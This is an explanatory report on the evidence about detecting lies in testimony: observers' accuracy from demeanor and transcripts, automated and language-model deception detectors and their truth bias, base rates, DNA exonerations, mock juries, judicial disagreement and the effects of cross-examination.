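All four numbers are correlations. The 0.21 is accuracy, the correlation between what observers judged and what was true. The 0.36 measures how well a statistical formula that combines several cues predicts who is lying. The 0.63 measures how well a similar formula predicts whom the observers will disbelieve. The 0.93 measures how closely the two formulas' predictions agree. If observers weighted the cues perfectly, the 0.93 would become 1, but accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23. If the cues to lying were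 as informative as the cues in other kinds of judgment that psychologists have studied, where the figure corresponding to 0.36 averages 0.80, accuracy would be about 0.47.

The match of 0.93 is less certain than the other figures. Hartwig and Bond could not measure it directly, so they divided the overall accuracy by the other two numbers. This is valid only if the part of lying that the cues don't explain is uncorrelated with the part of observers' judgments that they don't explain. If the two were weakly correlated, as in other fields, the match would be between 0.73 and 0.86. Even at 0.73, perfect weighting of the cues would raise accuracy only to about 0.27, so the weakness of the cues would still be the main problem.

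Teaching jurors which cues to watch for would therefore help them little. Hartwig and Bond think it is more promising to make liars and truth tellers behave more differently.

### Watching, listening and reading

Many studies have compared people who watch a witness with people who read the transcript, and the viewers are generally no better at recognizing lies. This suggests that seeing and hearing a witness may not give a trial judge an advantage over an automated adjudicator that only reads statements.

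In Bond and DePaulo's review, people who watched silent video were right 50.5 percent of the time, which is practically chance. Those who had only sound were right 53 percent of the time, and those who had both sound and video 54 percent. In experiments that compared formats directly, people who read transcripts did better than people who watched silent video and did not differ significantly from people who had sound, with or without video. Few experiments included transcripts, so a small difference could have gone unnoticed. Readers were also more skeptical than people who had both sound and video.

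One of the most thorough comparisons is a 1979 experiment by Hocking and colleagues that Wellborn describes. Criminal justice students lied or told the truth in filmed interviews, believing that their performance would be reported to their school. The researchers then presented the interviews to 719 observers in 14 formats. When the questions were about facts, observers with sound and a full color picture were right 63.7 percent of the time, and those with only a transcript were right 62.5 percent of the time. In the formats without words, average accuracy fell to 46.7 percent.

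Other experiments that Wellborn describes found no advantage in watching the speaker. Miller and Fontes found that people were equally accurate with transcripts and video, and not significantly better than chance with either. Maier and Thurber found that people who read or heard an interview were right about 77 percent of the time and people who watched it only 58 percent, though the interviewees were acting out a script rather than really lying. In 1924, Marston had two juries hear twelve witnesses in person and two others read the testimony. The juries that heard the witnesses made less accurate findings, partly because both believed a liar who told an absurd story with great self-confidence. Four juries are too few to prove much, but their mistake resembles that of mock jurors who trusted confident eyewitnesses.

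Wellborn concludes that demeanor is probably even less useful in real trials than in these experiments, after considering several differences that might make it more useful. Jurors deliberate, but a juror who is good at reading faces would have trouble persuading the others to rely on that skill. Witnesses also prepare, often with a lawyer's advice on how to appear, and this is more likely to hide signs of lying than to reveal them.

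### Veiled witnesses

According to Leach, Ammar and colleagues (2016), in *Less is more?*, American, British and Canadian judges have barred witnesses from testifying in a niqab, a veil that covers the face except for the eyes. One of their reasons was that a fact-finder needs to see a witness's face to detect lies.

Leach and colleagues tested this belief in two experiments with 523 participants in total, according to PsyBlog. Some witnesses wore a niqab, some wore a hijab, which covers the hair but not the face, and some wore neither. Observers did no better than chance at judging the unveiled witnesses, but judged witnesses in either veil more accurately.

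The usual explanation is that a veil removes a distraction. According to the University of Portsmouth, without nonverbal behavior, observers had to rely on what the witnesses said, which was a better guide. But this does not explain why the hijab also helped, since it leaves the whole face visible. A commentary published by WPSU (2016), a public radio station in Pennsylvania, suggests that veiled witnesses may have tried less hard to seem truthful because they felt less closely observed. On either explanation, the results do not support the judges' belief that covering a witness's face makes lies harder to detect.

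A veil can also affect how credible a witness seems. Lancaster University's *Women who wear Muslim garments in court are viewed as more credible* reports that sexual assault victims who testified in a hijab or niqab made a better impression than uncovered women. The finding concerns perceived credibility, not accuracy, and Weyam Fahmy, who led the study, thinks it raises a question about fair trials. A system that reads only the words would avoid this bias, unless the text mentioned the clothing.

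### What a transcript leaves out

These tests measure only whether people can recognize lies, but demeanor can be useful in other ways. Suppose a lawyer asks, "You didn't see him leave, did you?" and the witness frowns, hesitates and answers "Yes." She may mean that she saw him leave, or she may be agreeing that she did not. A judge who notices the frown can ask her to explain, but a transcript records only her answer. A judge may also notice that a witness cannot hear well, is struggling with the interpreter's translation, is being sarcastic or is too upset to continue.

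In Tribe's triangle, these are mostly problems of narration, where the fact-finder misunderstands what a witness means. Lie-detection experiments do not show how often demeanor prevents such misunderstandings, because they score only judgments of honesty. An automated adjudicator that can question a witness could avoid some of them by asking her to answer in a full sentence. One that receives only a finished transcript should treat an answer like this "yes" as ambiguous.

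The objection that a machine cannot see the witness is therefore weak when it concerns detecting lies and stronger when it concerns understanding what the witness means. All the readers in the transcript experiments were human, so only tests of software can show whether a machine reads testimony as well as a person does.

### How accurate lie-detection software is

To build a lie detector for text, researchers collect statements, label them as true or false, convert each one into numbers, such as counts of certain words, and train a program to predict the labels. They then test the program on statements not used in training. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 years of this work in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, covering 289 reports and 6,136 programs. The 3,653 programs with data suitable for pooling had an average accuracy of 74.4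 percent for an equal mix of truths and lies.

The software's accuracy is 20 points above the human average, but the comparison favors the software. The programs had learned from labeled examples, often from the same collection as the test statements, whereas Bond and DePaulo's participants had no training and judged on the spot. Trained people who score a transcript for features such as sensory detail reach about 70 percent. Interviewers who make lying more mentally demanding reach 71 percent, compared with 56 percent in standard interviews. Loconte and colleagues think these similar results from different methods suggest a ceiling of 70 to 75 percent for detecting lies from words.

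More advanced software has not exceeded this limit. Large language models were 1.2 points less accurate than simple statistical programs. Somewhat smaller language models that researchers had trained further on labeled lies and truths were 3.5 points more accurate than the simple programs. This extra training may explain the difference, since researchers mostly gave the large models only a written instruction. The result for large models comes from only 12 reports, and Loconte and colleagues finished searching for studies in March 2025, so it is weak evidence about models released since then.

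The data behind the average also have problems. Only 12 percent of the reports had verifiable ground truth, for example because the senders were describing a video that the researchers had also seen. In another 38 percent, researchers told people to lie or tell the truth but could not check what they wrote. In 26 percent, researchers inferred who was lying from evidence such as court verdicts or other people's impressions. A program that learns from people's impressions can at best learn to reproduce their guesses. Accuracy was 5.7 points higher when researchers relied on instructions alone than when they had verifiable ground truth, possibly because lies told on instruction differ more from the truth than ordinary lies do.

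A quarter of the reports used a collection of hotel reviews in which the genuine reviews came from the travel site Tripadvisor and the fake ones from paid workers on another website. A program could score well on it by recognizing differences between the two groups of writers that were unrelated to lying. The best protection against such shortcuts is to test a program on statements from a different source, but researchers did this with only 24 percent of the programs. In those tests, accuracy was 4.7 points lower on average, and in some studies it fell to chance when a program trained on one kind of lie, such as false opinions, was tested on another, such as false intentions.

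Tests of individual models show the same dependence on the data. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a few labeled examples and asked it to classify statements from three collections. It was right about 80 percent of the time on transcripts from real trials and 75 percent on the hotel reviews, but only 56 percent on people's descriptions of acquaintances they liked or disliked. The researchers who filmed these descriptions had told the speakers when to lie.

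The result for trials seems the most relevant to courts but is the hardest to interpret. The collection has only 121 clips, and its creators labeled statements as lies if the trial ended in a guilty verdict and as truths if it ended in an acquittal or a later exoneration. A model could do well by picking up signs of how the case ended. The verdicts may also be wrong, in which case an honest defendant who was convicted would be labeled a liar.

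In the same study, a specialized program trained on silent video scored 82 percent on the trial clips, which seems to favor demeanor. The same type of program scored 54 percent on the descriptions of acquaintances, so it may have learned something about the trial videos other than how liars look. Models that could process video but had no training on these collections were right 50 to 52 percent of the time from the picture alone, about the same as people who watch silent video.

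### Truth bias in language models

Language models can have a truth bias too, and its size depends on the model, the statements and the instructions. In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) describe an earlier study in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard were about as accurate as people but called almost every statement true. A prompt meant to make them suspicious did not change this. Another Google model had a truth bias when judging descriptions of friends, but leaned toward "lie" when judging interviews with students whom researchers suspected of cheating in a trivia game.

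Markowitz and Levine tested whether theories of deception help language models detect lies. They gave four models the principles of seven theories, one theory at a time, and had them judge 700 statements, about half of them lies. In half of the runs, the models also received relevant passages from the theory's main publications. Across 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.6 percent of the time, almost exactly the human average. The extra passages did not change accuracy.

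The choice of theory changed how often the models judged statements true. With truth-default theory, which holds that most communication is honest and that people normally believe it, the models called 88 percent of the statements true. With the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people volunteer details that others can check, they called only 32 percent true. Average accuracy stayed between 51 and 59 percent for all seven theories. Like the New Jersey instruction given to mock jurors, the theories mostly changed how readily statements were judged true and did little to improve the ability to tell true statements from false ones.

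If half the statements are lies and a model calls 88 percent of all statements true, it can catch at most 12 of every 50 lies. If it calls only 32 percent true, it must wrongly reject at least 18 of every 50 truths. Two automated adjudicators with similar accuracy could therefore treat the same honest witness very differently because their instructions are worded differently.

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, found that asking a model to reason before answering can also reverse its bias. With a simple prompt, the models tended to call statements truthful. Smaller models called more statements deceptive when told to reason step by step. Larger models mostly favored calling statements truthful whichever prompt they received, and were not much more accurate.

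The researchers used an unusual definition of lying. They asked people to argue for a claim, and counted the text as deceptive if the writer did not believe the claim, whether or not it was true. Every type of software performed close to chance on these texts, including programs that did well on other collections. The language models' explanations for their mistakes often cited factual correctness as a sign of honesty, even though the prompt had told them that the author's intention mattered more than accuracy.

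This confusion might matter less when a court is deciding what happened, because the fact-finder then cares more about whether a statement is true than whether the witness believes it. But a model that treats plausible statements as sincere will believe a liar with a plausible story and may call an honest witness a liar because something improbable happened to him. It also cannot reliably distinguish lying from error, which matters in a perjury case.

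### How liars can adapt

Most lie-detection software was trained on lies by people who did not know how it worked. A liar who knows that detailed statements look honest can add details. One who knows that the software looks for checkable facts can name a real restaurant or bus route, and a chatbot can supply such names in seconds. A liar who also has access to the detector can rewrite the statement until it passes.

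A liar may not need such help. Loconte and colleagues note that people often base a lie on a similar experience they really had, or insert a single false detail into a true account. A man who was at a café on Tuesday can describe that visit in full, with every sensory detail genuine, and change only the day to Wednesday. But 64 percent of the reports in Loconte and colleagues' review were about outright fabrication, so the software's average score is weak evidence of how well it detects lies of this kind.

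Adding checkable details is risky for a liar only if someone checks them. If a liar claims to have been at a particular café on a Wednesday when it was closed, a phone call will expose the lie, but a program that counts details will rate the statement as more honest because it names the café. A rule that rewards detail can also hurt honest people. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research showing that people who speak in a second language tend to give simpler and less detailed accounts, which can make true statements resemble lies.

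### When one statement in ten is a lie

Laboratory tests usually contain as many lies as truths, but an insurer or a court may face a very different mix. Suppose a detector is right about 74 percent of lies and 74 percent of truths, roughly the average that Loconte and colleagues found, and screens 1,000 statements, of which 100 are lies. It would correctly flag 74 lies but also wrongly flag 234 of the 900 true statements.

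If a detector that is right 74 percent of the time, on both lies and true statements, judges 1,000 statements of which 100 are lies, it will catch 74 lies and miss 26. It will also wrongly flag 26 percent of the 900 true statements, or 234. Of the 308 statements it flags, 76 percent will therefore be true. If half of the 1,000 statements had been lies, only 26 percent of the flagged statements would have been true. The detector is equally accurate in both cases, but when lies are rare, there are more true statements for it to flag by mistake.

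Unaided people would do worse. With the accuracy Bond and DePaulo found, they would catch 47 of the 100 lies and disbelieve 351 of the 900 truths, so 88 percent of their accusations would be false. Someone who believed every statement would be right 90 percent of the time but catch no lies. Loconte and colleagues estimated that when 90 percent of a collection belongs to one category, the average program is right 83.6 percent of the time, which is also worse than always choosing the larger category. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a lie detector when lies are rare.

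This makes truth bias look more sensible, since believing most people is reasonable when most people are honest. A detector can do the same by flagging only the most suspicious statements. If it still caught 74 of the 100 lies, it would have to clear about 92 percent of the true statements for half of its accusations to be correct. In practice, the stricter threshold would also make it miss more lies.

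The detector is more useful for clearing people. Of the 692 statements it does not flag, 666, or 96 percent, are true. But 90 percent of all statements were true to begin with, so the 96 percent figure is mostly due to the rarity of lies.

Nobody knows what share of disputed testimony is lies. It may well be higher than one in ten, since courts hear cases in which people contradict each other. But a contradiction does not prove that anyone lied. In the Bessemer City case, either account of the interviews could have been an honest mistake. If so, a perfect lie detector would have cleared both witnesses without establishing what happened.

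### How people respond to a machine's accusation

A false accusation does less harm if the person reviewing it can recognize it as false. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which human involvement made an otherwise accurate detector perform worse, and another in which people relied too much on a machine's advice. A reviewer who overrules the detector because a witness seems honest replaces its result with a judgment that is barely better than chance, but always accepting the detector's results would mean wrongly accusing 234 people in the example above.

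A machine may also make people more willing to accuse. Bond and DePaulo argue that people hesitate to call a statement a lie because it implies that the speaker is a liar, which is a serious charge. An official who can say that the computer flagged the statement might be less reluctant. That would weaken one source of truth bias but would not make the official better at telling lies from truths.

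Loconte and colleagues suggest that the software only mark relevant features of a statement instead of deciding whether the statement is a lie. It could, for instance, list the names, times and places that someone can check. This would be closer to how people discover lies in everyday life. Bond and DePaulo report that when people were asked how they had found out about a lie, they rarely mentioned the liar's behavior at the time. They had usually learned the truth days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from someone else.

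## Records of real cases, recorded deliberations and judges' own accounts

The parties in real cases have a lot to lose, and some risk prison, unlike participants in laboratory experiments. But the records usually lack ground truth, because a verdict shows only what a judge or jury concluded.

Court records also seldom show how jurors reached their verdict. Scottish law, for example, forbids researchers to ask jurors what they said in the jury room. Chalmers, Leverick and Munro's *Handle with care* cites two fairly reassuring studies from elsewhere. In 50 Arizona civil trials, almost half of jurors' written questions were attempts to check whether a witness's account was plausible. In New Zealand, researchers interviewed 575 jurors from 48 criminal trials and concluded that most had assessed witnesses carefully, though a minority rejected the prosecution's case over discrepancies in the alleged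 victim's testimony without considering the independent evidence. In interviews, however, jurors may forget or leave out the less creditable parts of the discussion. Recordings avoid this problem, but researchers usually have to make them with mock juries.

### What 64 mock juries discussed

Chalmers and his colleagues filmed two mock trials, each an hour long, in the High Court in Edinburgh, with actors as witnesses and a real judge giving the directions. In one trial, a man testified that the accused had stabbed him outside a bar, and the accused claimed self-defense. In the other, a woman testified that her former partner had raped her, and he said she had consented. Thirty-two juries watched each film, and 863 members of the public took part in all. The researchers recorded the juries' deliberations, which lasted up to 90 minutes, and counted how many juries raised each consideration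 at least once.

| Consideration | Assault juries (of 32) | Rape juries (of 32) | All juries (of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any aspect of content | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Motive to lie | 29 | 27 | 56 |
| Consistency with other evidence | 19 | 31 | 50 |
| Level of detail | 18 | 21 | 39 |
| Internal consistency | 17 | 12 | 29 |
| Any aspect of delivery | 24 | 30 | 54 |
| Body language | 23 | 25 | 48 |
| Level of emotion | 3 | 24 | 27 |
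| Nervousness | 15 | 12 | 27 |
| Confidence | 4 | 7 | 11 |

Jurors doubted witnesses who looked away, wrung their hands or licked their lips. One juror, who claimed to be familiar with body language, distrusted the accused because he "looked to the left quite a bit". Because the witnesses were actors, none of these gestures could have revealed a lie. The judge had told the jurors, as Scottish judges do, that they could consider body language, so the study cannot show how often they would have raised it unprompted.

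Only 11 juries mentioned confidence, although it was the strongest influence on verdicts in several mock-juror experiments. Each film had only one version, so jurors never heard the same witness sound more or less certain. They may also have responded to confidence without noticing.

The rape juries all saw the same performance, in which the woman became upset several times, but they disagreed about her emotions. Some jurors believed her because she was tearful, others thought she wasn't distressed enough, and others suspected her of acting. The assault juries barely mentioned emotion, although that trial also had an alleged victim. A judge could not correct for jurors' reactions to distress simply by telling them to give it less weight, because they disagreed about what it meant.

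Many juries also used sounder tests. In the assault trial, the accused said he had grabbed the knife from the other man, and jurors asked how he could have done so without injuring himself. In the rape trial, they compared both accounts with the woman's bruises. But some jurors held this corroboration against her, suggesting she had made up a story to fit the bruises. Others thought her testimony was too detailed for someone who had been through trauma. In 27 of the 32 rape juries, jurors speculated that she wanted revenge because the man would not resume their relationship, though the only contact between them since it ended had been two short phone calls.

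Jurors' own experience sometimes helped. On one assault jury, a man who had once been hit with a cleaver said he had not felt the wound at the time, which made it more plausible that a man who had been stabbed could pick up a knife. An AI judge's training data might supply such facts, but it might equally supply the stereotypes about rape that some of these jurors held.

According to Chalmers and Leverick in *The truth about jurors and body language*, Thomas Ross, a senior Scottish lawyer, criticized the study and called its participants "pretend" jurors. The participants were all eligible for real jury service, and their arguments often became heated. Some talked about the witnesses as if they had forgotten they were watching actors. A more serious limitation is that the table counted a jury as raising a consideration even if it came up in only one remark, so the figures show which considerations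 jurors raised but not how much each one affected the verdict.

### What DNA tests revealed about confident witnesses

DNA exonerations are rare cases in which court records can be checked against ground truth about who committed the crime. Garrett's *Judges and Wrongful Convictions* examined the cases of the first 250 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction. Eyewitnesses had misidentified 190 of them. Garrett obtained trial records for 161 of these 190 cases, and almost all the eyewitnesses were certain by the time they testified.

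In the best-known case, a man raped Jennifer Thompson, a college student, in Burlington, North Carolina, in 1984. The National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014) traces how her confidence in her identification of the attacker grew. Police showed her six photographs. She hesitated between two, then pointed to Ronald Cotton and said, "I think this is the guy." A detective asked whether she was sure, and she answered, "Positive." When she asked how she had done, the detectives told her she had done great.

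Cotton was the only man from the photographs whom the police then put in a live lineup. Thompson again hesitated between two people before saying that Cotton "looks the most like him". The lead detective told her she had picked the same person as before. At trial she was "absolutely sure", and Cotton received a life sentence. According to *Ronald Cotton (Burlington, North Carolina)*, the jury did not hear that a second victim had failed to pick him out. He had served ten and a half years when DNA tests cleared him and implicated Bobby Poole. At a hearing after the trial, Thompson had seen Poole and said she had never seen him before.

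Accounts of Thompson's early confidence differ. *Eyewitness Errors and Wrongful Convictions* (2010) reports that she claimed to be "100% certain" all three times she identified Cotton. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because she went from "I think" to "Positive" within a single conversation. If an officer had written down only her last answer, the file would have shown a confident first identification.

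Garrett found that in 92 of the 161 trials, or 57 percent, witnesses reported that they had been uncertain at an earlier identification or had identified someone else. In 125 trials, or 78 percent, there was evidence that police had used suggestive procedures, such as presenting the suspect alone or making him stand out in a lineup.

In *Convicting with confidence?*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) warn against reading the 57 percent as the share of witnesses whose confidence grew. Witnesses testified that they had been unsure of their first identification in only 34 of the trials (21 percent). In 64, witnesses had at first picked a filler, another suspect or nobody, and in 15 they said they had never seen the attacker's face. (Some trials had more than one of these problems, and the 2020 paper puts the total at 91.) Police had recorded the entire identification procedure in only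 four cases, so almost everything known about the witnesses' early confidence comes from what they remembered at trial. Their confidence may have grown in many more cases, or some witnesses may have been confidently wrong from the start.

This matters for the argument that a witness's confidence is trustworthy at a properly run first lineup. Police Chief Magazine's *The Changing Story of Eyewitness Confidence and the Validity of Identification* argues that eyewitness memory is mostly reliable and that it is unfair to blame the witnesses for these convictions. Berkowitz and colleagues accept that early doubt is a warning sign, but they say the records are too poor to show that no mistaken witness in the DNA cases was highly confident at first. They also point out that a lineup may not be the first test of a witness's memory. In 321 of 703 exonerations involving mistaken eyewitnesses, the innocent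 person first became a suspect because of an eyewitness's memory, for instance when a victim thought she saw her attacker in the street.

Another limitation of exonerations is that every case in the collection is a wrongful conviction. To show that suggestive procedures make convictions less reliable, researchers would also need to know how often police used them when the suspect was guilty. The cases are also not typical of crime in general. DNA is most useful for proving who committed a rape by a stranger, and in such trials the victim has often identified the defendant.

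Garrett did have a comparison group for one question, whether appeal courts noticed something was wrong. Before DNA cleared them, the exonerees won reversals in 13 percent of the cases with written decisions. The rate was no different for other defendants convicted of similar crimes in the same states and years. Unless many of those defendants were also innocent, the courts did little to distinguish innocent defendants from guilty ones. In 10 percent of the exonerees' cases with written decisions, judges called the evidence of guilt "overwhelming".

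Some of that evidence only looked like corroboration. Nathaniel Hatchett confessed to a rape, and a judge convicted him although DNA tests had already excluded him. The judge cited an "abundance of corroboration" for the confession. Garrett studied 40 false confessions and found that all but two included details of the crime that must have come from the police. A confession that matches the crime scene proves little if the interrogators supplied the details, because the confession is then not an independent source.

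### Judges compared with juries and with each other

Judges have more practice than jurors, but where researchers have measured their lie detection, it is not much better. For *Who Can Catch a Liar?* (1991), Paul Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan showed filmed interviews to several professional groups, including 110 judges, who were right about 57 percent of the time. Leggatt also cites a second review by Bond and DePaulo, from 2008, which looked for gifted individuals whom an average could hide. Across 88 studies, the best and worst participants differed in accuracy by 44.4 percentage points on average, and luck alone would have produced a difference of 44.2. Participants did differ by more than luck in how readily they believed others, with the most and least trusting about 50 points apart, compared with the 36 that luck would produce.

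For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in 3,576 criminal trials how they would have decided the case without a jury. Judge and jury agreed in about 78 percent of trials. The jury was more lenient in 19 percent and the judge in 3 percent. In 2005, Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues reported nearly the same level of agreement in more than 300 trials. Judges were again more willing to convict, especially when the evidence was neither strong nor weak. This pattern suggests that juries require stronger proof than judges do.

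How often judges and juries agree limits how accurate they can be on average. If they disagree about guilt in 22 of 100 trials, one of them must be wrong about what happened in each of those 22. Even if every shared verdict were correct, they would make 22 errors in 200 decisions, an average accuracy of 89 percent. This measures only factual accuracy, since an acquittal can be legally right even if the defendant committed the crime. The true figure could be much lower, because a judge and a jury who hear the same mistaken witness may both believe her. In one of Garrett's cases, a judge admitted a victim's identification of McKinley Cromedy partly because "she was very certain", and the jury convicted him. DNA tests later showed that he was not the attacker.

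Asylum decisions show how far professional fact-finders can differ. Applicants often have few documents, so the outcome may depend on whether the adjudicator believes them. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag reported that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88 percent. If both had decided the same 100 claims at those rates, they would have disagreed on at least 83.

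The two judges heard different claims, and they may have disagreed about the law as well as about whom to believe. But differences in the claims are unlikely to explain such a large gap between judges hearing applicants from the same country in the same court. In the lie-detection studies, people vary much more in how trusting they are than in how well they recognize lies, which may help explain the gap.

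### The judges' debate over documents and demeanor

Leggatt made an influential case for relying on documents in *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2013), a dispute about investment advice that he decided as a trial judge in London. He wrote that people wrongly assume vivid or confident memories are accurate, and that litigation itself can alter memories. A witness typically has a stake in one side's success, goes over a written statement that lawyers have drafted, and rereads it before trial. Leggatt concluded that a judge in a commercial case should rely little, if at all, on what witnesses recall of meetings and conversations, and should instead draw inferences from documents and known or probable facts. He still valued cross-examination as a way to test the documents and learn about a witness's motives.

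*Gestmin* was mainly about honest mistakes. In his 2022 speech, Leggatt turned to lying and demeanor. Before he began, organizers polled about 200 people in the audience, and 85 percent said a witness's demeanor may offer important information about honesty. Leggatt replied that this is a factual claim, which judges cannot establish by citing earlier judges who believed it. He added that if seeing a witness's face were essential, blind people could not serve as judges or jurors.

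He also described experiments by the psychologist Tim Levine, who chose interviews in which the speaker's manner either matched or contradicted the truth. Observers were typically right 70 to 80 percent of the time when honest people looked honest and liars looked dishonest, but only 30 to 40 percent of the time when appearances were misleading. Experienced government agents did worst with honest-looking liars, who fooled them 85 percent of the time. Such a liar may more easily deceive a judge who has learned to pay close attention to demeanor.

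Other judges have defended seeing witnesses live. In 2021 the English Court of Appeal held that a judge may consider the impression a witness makes when documents are unlikely to settle the facts. Leggatt's approach is hard to apply in such cases. When a child is injured at home, for example, there are no emails to show what happened. But a lack of documents does not make demeanor more informative. If the remaining evidence is evenly balanced, the burden of proof can decide the case.

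The same court had already limited *Gestmin* in *Kogan v Martin* (2019), a dispute over who wrote a screenplay. It held that judges must consider all the evidence, including recollections, even when they know that memory is faulty. This objection has some force even when a judge reads documents carefully, because people also write records to mislead, and important conversations may go unrecorded. A rule that always favored documents would also benefit the party that keeps the records.

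Timony (2000), then chief administrative law judge at the US Federal Trade Commission, made a broader defense of demeanor evidence in *Demeanor Credibility*. The paper gives the example of a film character who repeats "I shot the store clerk" in disbelief but appears in the transcript to confess. The example shows that demeanor can clarify what a speaker means, but not that it can reveal a lie. When Canada's Supreme Court considered whether a witness could wear a niqab, the majority relied on tradition, describing the use of demeanor as "backed by centuries of practice". Ontario's Court of Appeal has since acknowledged a "growing understanding of the fallibility" of judging credibility by demeanor, in a judgment quoted in Slaw's *Stop Assessing Credibility Outside of the Box* (2023).

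Live testimony can also be justified by the transparency it gives courts, even if watching witnesses does not help judges detect lies. The New Zealand Supreme Court (2016) connected oral trials with the importance of transparency, while accepting that demeanor generally gives little or no help in recognizing lies. A public hearing lets people see how a court treats the parties, which they could not see if the judge read the file in private.

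Disagreement about demeanor affects real cases. Leggatt compared two English judgments issued within days of each other in July 2022. In each case, the judge had to decide whether a father had injured his baby. One judge warned herself that it was unsafe to draw inferences from demeanor. The other seems to have given substantial weight to her impression that the father was "honest" and "wholly believable". We cannot tell from the judgments which method gave the right answer.

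### Past verdicts as training data

A developer could train an automated adjudicator on thousands of past cases, using the judges' findings as the correct answers. The model would learn to predict whom judges believe rather than who is right. The trial videos used in lie-detection research have the same problem.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 past disputes, and the judges believed the right side in 800 of them. If the developer used the judges' findings as labels, a model that reproduced every finding would score 100 percent despite being wrong about 200 disputes. A model that always identified the true account would score only 80 percent, so a developer who compared the two scores would choose the worse model.

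Training on many judges' decisions could still remove some errors. A model that learned from both Miami judges might treat similar applicants alike, and mistakes that varied randomly from judge to judge would partly cancel out, but errors most judges share would remain. If courts have usually believed witnesses who were confident at trial, a model trained on their verdicts will probably learn to rate such witnesses as credible. Cotton's conviction would be in its training data as an example of a confident witness who was right.

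The written reasons for a decision may not reveal these mistakes. A Canadian judge quoted by Denault gave a man's testimony little weight partly because he coughed, fidgeted and scratched his neck, but few judgments are so specific. Timony notes that an American trial judge who names a physical sign of dishonesty risks reversal on appeal, and recommends that judges describe demeanor in general terms. If a judge disbelieved a witness for fidgeting but the record contains only the witness's words, a model trained on that record may learn to distrust whatever the witness happened to say.

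Appeals cannot reliably correct the labels, since the exonerees won reversals no more often than similar defendants. DNA results can correct them, but most criminal cases have no biological evidence to test, so the cases that DNA can settle may be more useful for testing a model than for training one. A developer could give the model the original trial records of people later exonerated, without the DNA results, and see how often it accepted the false identifications. A model that rejected every identification would pass, so the test would also need cases in which DNA confirmed that the witness had picked the right person.

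## Experiments on cross-examination, jury instructions and expert testimony

The mistaken eyewitnesses in Garrett's DNA cases testified in a system that relies on cross-examination to expose such errors. According to Epstein (2007), the US Supreme Court in *Watkins v. Sowders* treated identifications like any other testimony and held that cross-examination was enough to test them. Courts can also let an expert testify about memory, and judges can give jurors special instructions or order them to disregard evidence they should not have heard.

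The main question about each safeguard is whether it helps jurors tell strong testimony from weak or only makes them more skeptical of all testimony. Cross-examination can also change the testimony itself, so its effect on witnesses is a separate question.

### What cross-examination does to witnesses

In *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (2011), Valentine and Maras showed adults a video of a mock crime. Half of them then picked up false details in a discussion with another witness. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined everyone. The witnesses changed many of their answers, both correct and incorrect. Afterwards, the misinformed witnesses were no less accurate than the others, but only because the questioning had reduced accuracy, not because it had removed the false details.

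Zajac and Hayne designed a similar test for five- and six-year-olds in 2003. The children took part in a staged event, answered simple questions about it, and later faced cross-examination-style questions. When researchers repeated the test with nine- and ten-year-olds, these older children changed over 40 percent of the answers they had first got right. They were more likely to change wrong answers than right ones, yet their overall accuracy fell.

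Cross-examination can make a child's testimony less accurate even when the child changes wrong answers more often than right ones, if most answers were right to begin with. Suppose a child answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, then changes 40 percent of the right answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones. The child corrects 12 errors but makes 32 new ones, so accuracy drops from 80 to 60 percent. Jurors who took every change as an admission of error would be misled, because 32 of the 44 changed answers (73 percent) were right the first time, compared with 86 percent of the answers the child kept. A change is therefore a reason to doubt the original answer slightly more, but not to reject it.

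Fading memory does not seem to explain the loss of accuracy. In another experiment, five- and six-year-olds visited a police station and answered questions about it a few days later. Cross-examination made them less accurate whether it took place within days of that first interview or eight months later.

Cross-examination had more success against deliberate lies in *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*. Researchers coached some children to report a misdeed they had not seen and others to deny one they had seen. Most complied in the first interview. Cross-examination then drew the truth from the coached children more effectively than repeating the ordinary questions, as the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore had claimed it would. But it also led uncoached children to retract true accusations. When a child retracts an accusation under cross-examination, the retraction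 alone therefore doesn't show a court whether the accusation was false.

Courts have made testifying easier for children, for instance by letting them use closed-circuit television, but *Disorder in the courtroom* (2016) reports no changes to cross-examination itself. One possible remedy is the intermediary, a specialist who helps a witness communicate. In the exploratory study *Intermediaries and cross-examination resilience in children*, children who had an intermediary gave in less often when barristers challenged their accounts.

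### What fact-finders learn from cross-examination

Cross-examination could still do more good than harm if it helped fact-finders recognize which witnesses were wrong. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* lists three conditions for this. The lawyer must know what makes an identification unreliable, the jurors must know enough to see why the lawyer's questions matter, and they must be able to apply that knowledge to the case.

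It also helps if someone can check the answers. Suppose a witness says she recognized a robber across a parking lot at night. A lawyer who has the maintenance log can ask whether the lamps were on and, if she says yes, show that they were out of order that week. This gives the judge evidence about her testimony that doesn't depend on how she behaved. A lawyer without the log can only ask whether she is sure. Her reply mostly shows how well she copes with pressure, which favors witnesses who are calm, well prepared or practiced at lying.

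The experiments provide little evidence that cross-examination helps fact-finders distinguish accurate testimony from inaccurate testimony. The witnesses to the staged calculator theft all testified under cross-examination, yet jurors' belief in them was almost unrelated to their accuracy. In a study of children who lied or told the truth, adults classified 49.4 percent of the accounts correctly after direct examination and 52.3 percent after cross-examination, both about chance.

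When police praise a witness's choice from a lineup, the praise makes accurate and mistaken witnesses harder to tell apart. In *Cross-Examination Fails to Safeguard Against Feedback Effects on Eyewitness Testimony*, Lebensfeld and Smalarz (2023) tested whether cross-examination corrects this problem. They showed 128 people either a witness's direct testimony alone or the direct testimony followed by cross-examination. Cross-examination did not restore people's ability to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones.

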